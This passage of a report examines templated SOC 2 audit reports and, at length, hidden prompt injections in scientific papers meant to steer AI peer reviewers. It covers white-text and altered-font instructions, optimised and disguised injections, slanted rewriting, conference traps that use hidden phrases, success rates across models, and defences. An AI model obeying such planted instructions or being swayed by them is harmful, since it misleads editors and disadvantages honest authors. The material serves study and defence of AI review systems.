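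An AI reviewer that receives one folder is in a similar position. A language model retains nothing from earlier folders unless the software around it stores their contents and supplies them again. If 259 hospitals had each given one of these reports to the same model without such storage, it would have read every copy of the sentence about customers but could not have compared any two of them.

An AI reviewer might still have found something wrong in the reports. DeepDelver alleges that every Type II report listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control, then gave a result about cyber incidents that had nothing to do with insurance. DeepDelver also alleges that the reports from Delve's usual auditor were labeled as covering all five SOC 2 subjects but included tests only for security. A model that reads every page should catch contradictions like these more reliably than a busy manager.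 But these are template errors, and the template's owner can correct them once for all future clients.

Comparing SOC 2 reports across clients is technically easy, but the reports are hard to get because they are confidential and go only to specified parties. A large buyer may hold hundreds from its suppliers, and an audit firm holds all of its own. A hospital with six suppliers has little to compare, but it could ask an insurer or an industry group to make the comparison if the suppliers agreed to share their reports.

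### What the AICPA advises

Accountants had noticed reports like these before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien did not name Delve, and Schellman competes with firms that sell cheap reports.

In guidance sent in May 2026, the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect samples of other firms' finished work, that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, 2026). A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an unreasonably fast audit, may need to pick several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The reviewer then compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical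 risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures suggest that the firm has not followed professional standards.

This focus on the parts that should differ between clients is sensible because it allows for the standard wording that Delve defends. Five files are enough to reveal the copying if a firm copies everything, but if only a quarter of its reports came from a template, a random five would include two or more templated reports about 37% of the time. Software could compare all the reports, and a person could then read the closest matches.

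Comparing text will become less useful as language models make rewording easy. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's product contained almost no AI and relied on templates, which is why a simple text search found so many matches. A company using a current model could give each client differently worded minutes and a different, plausible list of risks. Reviewers would then have to look for patterns that survive rewording, such as an audit firm that never finds a fault or signs more reports than its staff could have done the testing for. The AICPA's attention to unreasonable timelines should help.

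The AICPA also wants auditors to examine their business ties with companies that sell compliance software. An auditor may be less independent if one seller refers most of its clients, or sets its fee or deadlines, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). Some contracts make the auditor pay the seller for access to evidence. A model that reads only the finished report can't detect such terms, so a buyer should ask about them separately.

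### When any document is cheap to make

The same problem affects invoices, receipts and internal approvals. Debevoise's *Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024) warned that employees could use AI to forge the approvals their employers require for payments to new suppliers, changes of bank details or expense claims. An auditor who asks for proof of approval would then receive a convincing record of an approval that nobody gave.

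Asking for more documents may not help. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a supposed whistleblower who sent a journalist a plausible photo of an Uber Eats staff badge, generated by Google's Gemini, as proof of identity. When the journalist asked for further material, the source first said he was afraid of getting caught, but within minutes he agreed to provide it. Auditors have traditionally matched an invoice with an order and a delivery note, but a model can now produce all three together, so agreement between documents from the same company is weaker evidence than it was.

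Auditors therefore have more reason to look at the systems that documents supposedly came from. *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, advises tracing each control to its source system and checking that it worked over time. Compliance software can help if it connects to a client's systems and collects records automatically. DeepDelver counted 14 working connections in Delve's product and alleged that the other hundred or more were forms for uploading screenshots, while Delve claims to have more than 120 automated connections.

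Screenshots are poor evidence of a company's security even when they are genuine. DeepDelver's colleagues took screenshots of their laptop settings once, and these showed neither a user's name nor a device number. An auditor could not tell whose laptop it was or whether the owner changed the settings back afterwards. The auditor would get better evidence by choosing the laptops and watching an employee open the settings on each one, or by watching an employee run the search that produces a log. This makes it much harder to substitute a prepared file, although the company still controls the system and could have altered the records beforehand.

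Some controls allow a stronger test. To check backups, the auditor can pick a file and watch an employee restore it, which the employee couldn't do if the company had only invented its backup logs. But a successful restoration in June does not show that the company made backups in February. To check that, the auditor still needs the company's records.

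## Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Peer reviewers judge a scientific paper mainly from the manuscript, which its authors write. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (1 July 2025) reported that 17 papers contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Conferences have since hidden their own instructions in papers to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules.

### What Nikkei found

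All 17 papers were preprints (manuscripts that researchers post online before peer review) on the site arXiv. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including KAIST in South Korea, Waseda University in Japan and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science. The authors put the instructions in white text or extremely small type.

The authors exposed their hidden instructions by posting the papers on arXiv, which encourages researchers to upload the source files behind their PDFs and lets anyone download them. An article republished by Philosophy News as *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* suggests that the authors forgot to remove the text first. Some deleted it in later versions, but arXiv keeps the earlier ones. A manuscript sent only to a conference would have left no such trace, so the true number of cases is unknown.

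One co-author, an associate professor at KAIST, told Nikkei the hidden text was "inappropriate" and planned to withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would set guidelines on the use of AI. A co-author at Waseda defended the text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 papers with hidden instructions, one more than Nikkei, because Lin ran a separate search of arXiv for typical phrases on 7 July. *Nature* also found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*. Its number of institutions is probably higher than Nikkei's because *Nature* counted all the authors and Nikkei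 only the lead authors. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded unusually, so 18 is a minimum.

Lin sorted the instructions into four types:

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A favourable review, in two cases with no weaknesses highlighted |
| Accept paper | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with praise for impact, rigour and novelty |
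| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A plan for the whole review, including which faults to mention |

The most carefully designed instructions were the detailed outlines, which listed four strengths to praise and four trivial faults to mention, such as the formatting of figures. An editor might wonder about a review with no criticism, but one that followed this outline would look normal.

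In Lin's own test, the hidden text had no effect when the model was explicitly asked for negative or critical comments. This suggests that reviewers are most at risk when they upload a paper and ask for a review without saying much about what they want.

### The authors' defence

The Waseda professor argued that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so text that normally only AI reads affects only reviewers who break the rules. An anonymous author interviewed in the Philosophy News article compared hiding such text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it. This author had earlier received a review that they believed was written entirely by AI. The reviewer did not respond to follow-ups, and the editors did not assign anyone else.

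Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as a request to review a different paper. The 18 papers instead contained instructions to give praise. Lin also objects that the defence benefits authors either way, because the hidden text earns a good review if nobody notices it, and they can call it a test of the reviewer if somebody does.

Lin has the better argument. A trap has to produce evidence of who fell into it, and a favourable review written by a model looks much like one written by a person. The author would gain a better chance of acceptance and still not know whether the reviewer had used AI. A hidden request for praise also harms other authors competing for the same places, rather than the reviewer.

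Asked why the hidden text didn't tell the model to refuse the review or supply a risotto recipe, the anonymous author reasonably replied that a reviewer would notice and work around it. That is true of recipes, but an author who wanted to detect AI use could have asked for something less conspicuous, such as a made-up citation. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a method for finding hidden instructions, describes one designed for this purpose. The anonymous author also called the hidden text "a small payback", which sounds more like retaliation than detection.

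ICML agreed with Lin. Its organisers had found similar text in papers already accepted for 2025, and in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) they said that hiding an instruction to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers are not supposed to accept one. They allowed hidden instructions that only detect the use of AI. Another major conference rejected one of the anonymous author's papers for misconduct, although its published policies did not explicitly forbid the practice.

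In July 2025 Lin found no hidden instructions in published papers or on SSRN, another preprint site. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) has since reported a case in each. The first was in a biomechanics journal paper that the publisher has retracted. Nick Brown, who investigates research errors and misconduct, found the second in an SSRN preprint by searching the PDF for the word "ignore". The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that exactly matched the colour of the graph, and it asked for a review that was balanced but good in the end. The search was easy, but somebody had to think of doing it, and an author can avoid detection by choosing other words.

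### How ICML caught reviewers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 papers for 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023. The conference had 17,886 reviewers and two policies on their use of language models. The conservative policy banned models entirely, while the permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers imposed the ban only on reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

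The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain that they drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. The instruction was for a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

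An honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by chance, because the odds of picking any particular pair were below one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag at least one review under the ban. A person also read each flagged review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

This is much stronger evidence than a result from an ordinary AI-text detector, which ICML did not use. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five such detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written because a model had polished the prose.

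The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the method had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors who had to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. This severe penalty also affected co-authors who may not have known how their colleague wrote reviews.

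The trap probably also missed much of the rule-breaking. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues after the reviews, 22.5% of the respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using a language model. That share of respondents is not directly comparable with the 1%, which is a share of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy. Someone who asked a chatbot to explain a proof would also have broken the ban without triggering the trap. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless cases, especially as the method was public for almost the entire review period.

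### NeurIPS and the objections about trust

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. These were instructions for AI models to include phrases such as "The claims of the paper" (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The conference forbids reviewers to upload papers to AI chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, though they may use chatbots for background research.

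Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame and that hidden text will not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared the method with NeurIPS, said researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

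Auer's objection is weaker against ICML, because its reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban and anyone who read about the method could have known of the trap. NeurIPS was more secretive. Its committee told The Transmitter that discussing the hidden text in detail would make it less effective.

Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When this revealed an instruction in his first NeurIPS paper, he assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion about it. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The committee says it tells reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this does not help authors if the reviewer never reports it.

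A reviewer who finds a hidden instruction can therefore no longer assume that the author wrote it. If asked, the organisers can check whether the author did by comparing the reviewer's copy with the author's submission.

Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and in the conference's copy of her own paper. A reviewer who finds the instruction in one paper therefore knows what to remove from the others. An honest reviewer might also easily write "the claims of the paper", so the phrase would be weak evidence by itself. ICML's random pairs avoid both problems.

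### Steering and detecting with the same method

Authors who ask for praise and organisers who ask for telltale phrases both depend on a model obeying text in the paper. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. They ran 5,600 trials with ChatGPT and Gemini, using manuscripts from NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, published before November 2022, when high-capability language models were not yet widely available to the public.

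Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, describes how the researchers put invisible text in 100 papers and uploaded them through the chatbots' ordinary websites, as a reviewer would. They tried five kinds of instruction, two styles of wording and different positions in the document. A language model judged whether each attempt had worked. The researchers checked a 7.5% sample by hand and agreed with the model 95% of the time.

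ChatGPT followed the hidden text in 78% of trials and Gemini in 86%. Torrielli gives separate rates for four of the five instructions:

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Write a negative review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Include a phrase that identifies AI use | 90.3% | 88.8% |

The fifth instruction was for the model to send the user to a website instead of writing a review, so that organisers could record the visit. Instructions at the start of a paper worked better than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini.

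The positive reviews have the highest rate on ChatGPT, but they are harder to interpret than the negative ones because human reviews were already positive in tone. On a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1, human reviews averaged 0.83 for accepted papers and 0.82 for rejected ones, which also suggests that the scale does little to measure a paper's merit. With positive instructions, ChatGPT's reviews averaged only a little higher, at 0.97. Negative instructions lowered the average to 0.25 on ChatGPT and to almost zero on Gemini. A shift that large is hard to explain without the hidden text, although an author would have no reason to want it.

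Torrielli argues that if organisers can reliably use hidden text to detect pasted reviews, authors can reliably use it to manipulate reviews, because both exploit the same weakness. This seems right for any model that obeys hidden text indiscriminately. It also means the organisers' traps will catch fewer pasted reviews as models get better at resisting injection. Peer review would still benefit overall, since authors would also find it harder to get praise by adding a line of white text.

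The results apply to 2025 chatbots used with little care. They do not measure how current models perform in a system whose designers expect manipulation.

### When the conference runs the AI reviewer

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) built such a system for its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. It used OpenAI's GPT-5, which examined each paper in five stages, which included checking the mathematics and searching for related work. The model then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

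The organisers expected some authors to hide instructions in their papers. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said the system included both AI and conventional software to detect and flag such attacks, and that the organisers had tested it against known attacks. Biswas and colleagues kept the model's exact instructions secret so that authors could not tailor their papers to them.

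Bicakci's proposal for grant applications would give the model only what a person would see. AAAI's system was less strict. It used character-recognition software to make a second version of each paper, mainly because the model misread equations and tables in the PDF, but it also gave the model the PDF itself. OpenAI's software passes on both the text it extracts from a PDF and images of the pages, so white text could still reach the model unless the safeguards caught it first.

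The checks on finished reviews were also poorly suited to finding manipulation. A second model checked for offensive language, bias, missing sections and details that revealed the authors' identities, and the organisers read every review it flagged. These checks caught several papers that broke anonymity. But the second model did not have access to the papers, so it could not distinguish deserved praise from praise prompted by an author's hidden instructions.

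AAAI's best protection was to limit what the AI reviews could do. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, and people made all the decisions. Only 13.8% of the human reviewers and committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A successful hidden instruction would therefore often have gained the author little, but honest AI reviews often had little effect for the same reason.

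A hidden instruction could still have led the model to leave out a serious flaw. Biswas and colleagues tested their system by inserting 783 errors into published papers. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single simple prompt. Because the system missed more than a third of the errors even when no one had tried to manipulate it, a human reader who noticed that the AI review had missed an error would have had little reason to suspect the author.

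## Experiments on AI reviewers of papers

Beyond AAAI's own tests, researchers have measured how much an author can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They usually give a model two versions of the same paper and compare the reviews. One hidden sentence led some models to give nearly full marks, while others barely changed their scores. Rewriting the visible prose, which breaks no conference rule, often raised the score by about a point out of ten.

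### One hidden sentence in 898 papers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper as submitted, then again with one instruction, to be positive, added at the top of the first page. The researchers hid the instruction by altering the font. A PDF stores a code for each character, and the font determines which shape appears on the page. The codes spelled out the instruction, but the shapes looked like a copyright notice.

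The researchers then took the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, where 8 means a clear "accept", and counted how many got a higher score with the hidden text. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Released | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
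| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

GPT-4o-mini's results depend heavily on the venue. The instruction raised 96.43% of its low scores at NeurIPS 2022 but only 25.84% at ICLR 2025. The rating scale can't explain this, because the models used the same scale for ICLR 2023, where the rate was 91.9%. The Gemini models showed almost no difference between venues. A test on a single year's papers could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how easy a particular model is to manipulate.

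The rows are also hard to compare directly, because each covers only the papers that its model scored below 8. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only about 14% of them below 8, so its 75.6% refers to about 40 papers. ICLR had rejected about a quarter of the papers in that sample, so the Gemini model gave many rejected papers an 8 or higher even without hidden text.

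Li and colleagues also counted how often a review contained fewer criticisms after the injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer for about 39% of the low-scoring papers, though the scores it gave seldom rose. They conclude that a model can keep its score the same and still write a milder review. That may be right, but even a harmless change to a paper might alter the number of faults a model lists, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens.

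When the researchers varied the hidden text in papers reviewed by Gemini 3 Flash, wording mattered most. A request for the top score raised the scores of all low-scoring papers, while an order not to mention weaknesses raised only 37% of them. Repeating the instruction did not help. An instruction at the bottom of the paper raised 91% of the scores, compared with 73% at the top and 58% in the middle.

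Other studies disagree about the effect of the instruction's position. Torrielli found that instructions worked better at the start of a paper than at the end. Zhu and colleagues found only a slight difference with GPT-5-mini, which gave a score of 8 to 62.7% of papers when the instruction was on the first page and to 59.2% when it was in the middle. They suggest that submission sites scan the beginning and end of each document for suspicious text. Scanning every page would be safer, because the differences between positions are small and inconsistent.

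The benchmark's main experiment used one instruction, one hiding method, no defences and only machine-learning papers. It is a fair comparison of how models respond to a simple attack, but a determined author could devise a more effective one.

### Newer models and conflicting results

OpenAI's recent models resist hidden instructions much better than GPT-4o-mini did in 2024. Zhu and colleagues also found this improvement when they tested two generations on identical text. A hidden request for a perfect score succeeded in 30% of GPT-5-mini's reviews and nearly 57% of GPT-4o-mini's. A request to list only one weakness succeeded in 30% of GPT-5-mini's reviews and up to 81% of GPT-4o-mini's. But newer models aren't always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was as easy to influence as a Gemini model almost a year older.

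Results for a single model can also conflict. In the 2026 benchmark, hidden text raised between 10% and 20% of GPT-5-mini's low scores. Zhu and colleagues found that a general instruction to be positive raised GPT-5-mini's average score only from 6.86 to 7.21. However, in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) got the model to recommend accepting 100% of papers, compared with 54% without injection.

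The most likely explanation is where Keuper put the text. The model received its task in one message and the paper in another, and the injection came at the start of the second message, before the paper. The injection also gave a plain opinion about the paper followed by a request, without any order to ignore previous instructions. The model could easily have mistaken it for a note from the person who wanted the review. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models judge the source of a passage largely by how it sounds.

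Weak models can seem resistant to injections because they are bad at following any instructions. Three of Keuper's ten models hardly reacted to the injections, but they also gave scores that did not exist on the conference's scale in 56% to 70% of their reviews. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, which tested attacks on 1,136 papers from ICLR and the journal platform F1000Research. An attack succeeded if it raised the overall score by at least one point. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 46%, often failed to produce a usable review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, 80%, so Claude Haiku 4.5's good result in the 2026 benchmark doesn't show that Anthropic's models of that generation were generally safe.

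In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the hidden text worked mainly by suppressing criticism. GPT-4o's reviews contained an average of 1.37 fewer negative comments and only 0.13 more positive ones. An editor looking for extravagant praise would probably miss this.

Companies report much lower attack success rates for their 2026 models, but those rates come from tests of agents, where an attack usually counts as successful if the agent takes a forbidden action such as leaking data. Reviews are harder to protect, because the model is supposed to form an opinion of the text and the attacker only wants that opinion to be slightly more favorable.

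### Generous scores without an attack

Many AI reviewers score too generously even when papers don't try to manipulate them. Keuper had models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and told each model that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of submissions. Human reviewers had given a positive score, meaning at least "borderline accept", in 43% of their reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one to 94% of papers and Mistral Medium to 99%.

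Scores this high leave an author little to gain from an injection. A favourable injection moved Mistral Medium from 99% to 100%, which on its own would look like no effect. Keuper's unfavourable injection brought the same model down to 0%, which shows how much control the injected text had.

AI reviewers inflate scores most for weak papers. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's average score was 6.86 and the human average was 5.70. For ICLR, they set a pass mark of 5.0, which at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had met in the human reviews. GPT-5-mini gave at least that score to 479 of the 500 rejected papers.

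Stricter instructions from the reviewer had a larger effect than the authors' general injection. When Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as the most critical member of a leading conference's committee, the share of papers scoring 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The published distribution implies that the average fell by about one point, roughly three times the increase from the general injection. But the strict reviewer gave 73% of the papers a 6, so it was less generous without being much better at telling good papers from bad ones.

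People and models also report different faults. Unclear presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers listed, but only 5% of those GPT-5-mini listed. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models criticised clarity less often than people did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can interpret badly written text more easily than people can. This helps honest authors with poor English, but it also means a model may be less likely than a person to question a vague account of a method.

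### Fixed and optimised instructions

The hidden text in the 2025 incidents was mostly crude. An author with access to a similar AI reviewer can test a hidden instruction, read the resulting review and improve the wording before submitting the paper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025). They added hidden instructions in white text to the end of 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

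Their fixed instructions were four examples from real papers, one for each type that Lin had identified. For the optimised version, another model read each review and rewrote the instruction for up to three rounds, stopping early if the paper got a 10. The average scores out of ten were:

| AI reviewer | No hidden text | Best fixed instruction | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
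| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

Optimisation helped a good deal against Gemini, but against GPT-5 it was no better than the best instruction already in circulation, a detailed outline of the review the author wanted. The optimised scores are also somewhat inflated, because a model's scores vary between attempts and the researchers recorded the best score from each series.

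An author doesn't need to optimise an instruction against the model that will review the paper. An instruction optimised against GPT-5 raised Gemini's average score to 9.12 and DeepSeek's to 9.78, but one optimised against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's average by only 0.15. Optimising against the most resistant model seems to work best.

This weakens Bicakci's proposal that funding agencies keep their choice of model secret. However, Bicakci would also hide the review criteria, and all three of these reviewers used the same published criteria.

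### Disguised tasks and false endorsements

Authors can use hidden text to seek a good review without openly asking for one. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 such strategies on 13 models. Some used odd spellings or symbols to get past filters. Others presented the request as a harmless task, such as testing software or solving a puzzle. The rest cited false support for the paper, such as invented evidence or praise from experts. The models scored each paper on seven criteria, for a total of up to 35.

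The eight open models, which anyone can download, were easy to manipulate. The most effective strategy turned up to 86% of decisions into acceptances. The five commercial models were much harder to manipulate. No strategy changed any decision by GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the five, with at most 13% of its decisions changed, or about six papers.

The gap between the open and commercial models is probably not due to openness. The open models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and they reviewed 200 papers, while the commercial models reviewed 50. The acceptance rate of one open model, Tulu 3, rose by exactly the same amount under 11 different strategies, apparently because it fell back on a standard answer whatever the hidden text contained.

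Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable to requests that looked like puzzles. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow complicated instructions are more likely to work through the puzzle and carry out the request inside it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few papers, and GPT-5, which also follows complicated instructions well, was not affected.

False endorsements often backfired. A claim that experts at a workshop unanimously supported the paper lowered the total score by an average of 0.96 points from GPT-5 and 4.07 points from Falcon 3, a small open model. Invented evidence was more dangerous, increasing acceptances by 69% for Gemma 3, a small Google model, and by 61% for Mistral Small, but by no more than 4% for any commercial model.

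The researchers hid these claims in tiny white text, so the experiment can't show how a model would respond to a false endorsement printed openly in the introduction. A reviewer could try to check an open claim by looking up the workshop or asking the expert, but a model that reads only the manuscript can do neither.

### Slanted wording

An author can also get a higher score without hiding or inventing anything. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 500 recent preprints without changing the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Their software could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, but not add claims that the original paper did not support. It could also rephrase the description of the methods, but not change the facts in it.

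The software collected several AI reviews of a paper, identified the recurring complaints and chose from more than 20 ways of changing the presentation. It then collected new reviews and kept the changes only if they improved the outcome. After at most eight rounds, 75.1% of papers had gained at least one point on a ten-point scale, and the average gain was 1.21. Most papers started with scores in the rejection range, and some ended above the borderline for acceptance. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

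Ordinary polishing has a much smaller effect. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. Yang and colleagues likewise gained little from tidying tables and sentences, but much more from presenting earlier research in a way that made the paper look more original, or from adding analysis to the discussion.

Emphasising a paper's strengths reliably improved its review, but arguing against its weaknesses often made the review worse. AI reviewers also sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the author had only written about it at greater length. This is a serious problem for any review of written evidence, because a company that has no backups could get credit for writing a thoughtful page about the lack of them.

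Rewriting a paper's abstract can be enough to raise its scores from AI reviewers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote only the abstracts of 100 papers, about 3.5% of the text. Their main results cover the 80 that conferences had rejected. They tried three approaches, one of which exaggerated the paper's contribution, and counted a success only if the average score across eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. At least one approach succeeded for about 38% of papers. In those cases, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

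GPT-5.4 Mini is one of the most resistant models in the 2026 benchmark, where hidden text did not get it to raise any low-scoring paper to 8. Flattering prose can evidently still sway a model that resists planted instructions. The rewritten abstracts also worked on models other than the one used to write them, and each took about five minutes and cost $1 to produce.

AI reviewers seem to reward confident writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared confident and hesitant versions of the same papers. All six AI reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, though the evidence had not changed. Native-sounding English affected the marks for clarity, as is appropriate, but not the overall rating.

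Frank authors may lose out. *LLM-REVal* found that papers focused on limitations scored lower than comparable papers that proposed a method.

These experiments probably overstate what a typical rewrite achieves. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies searched for rewrites that raised the score and so emphasised the successes. That criticism applies to Yang and colleagues, who kept only the changes that helped, and to the average gains that Li, Zhang and colleagues report for successful attacks. The criticism matters less for judging the risk, because an author who wants a better score will also discard rewrites that fail.

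Human reviewers are surely influenced by presentation too, so a changed score does not prove that a model is worse than a person. Some evidence suggests that models are more sensitive to style than people are. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study of more than 99,000 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. In many fields, the complexity of an abstract's language was more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to an estimate of the experts' scores. This correlation does not show that complex language caused the higher scores, but it comes from real papers that nobody had rewritten for an experiment.

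### Defences and what they miss

**Marking text as data.** The simplest defence is to label the paper as material to assess and put the task in a separate message. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, most of the small open models still followed the hidden text. Zhu and colleagues mention two stronger designs. StruQ builds the separation between trusted instructions and other content into the system, and FATH adds coded tags that software can check. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers had developed most such defences for other kinds of outside content, and that nobody had systematically studied the problem for submitted documents. Even perfect separation would not help against slanted wording, because a confident abstract is part of the material the model has to assess.

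A model that receives only an image of a page can't follow instructions written in white text on a white background. Keuper found that ChatGPT and a common text-extraction program picked up white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini website did not. Mistral's document reader picked it up from a PDF but not from an image. Reading pages as images should also defeat the altered font in the 2026 benchmark, since an image would show only the copyright notice.

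Visible instructions still reach the AI reviewer, including any in a figure, and attackers can also alter the figures themselves. Zhao and colleagues changed scientific figures in ways that people would not notice, which raised the total score on eight criteria by up to 14 points out of 80. They had full access to the inner workings of the small models they attacked, so this result is closer to a worst case than to something most authors could do.

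**Comparing several models.** If hidden text works on Gemini but not on GPT-5, a large gap between their scores could alert an editor. But models also disagree about honest papers. In the 2026 benchmark, Llama 3.3 scored NeurIPS papers 2.43 points higher than human reviewers on average, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. An editor would therefore have to compare each score with what that model normally gives. The comparison fails if the same text works on every model, as the instruction optimised against GPT-5 largely did.

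Using several copies of one model adds less protection than using different models, because the copies share the same weaknesses. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested review systems that divide the work among several AI agents and found them still vulnerable to manipulation. A final agent that sees only the other agents' reviews cannot read text hidden in the paper, but it may still trust a review that the text has influenced.

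A detector searches the paper for planted instructions before or during the review. The general safety filter that Zhao and colleagues tried caught none of the injections, probably because asking for a good score isn't offensive. A language model told to look for manipulation caught every injection in their main test but also flagged every honest paper. On 17 real papers from Lin's collection, GPT-4o caught 11 and raised no false alarms.

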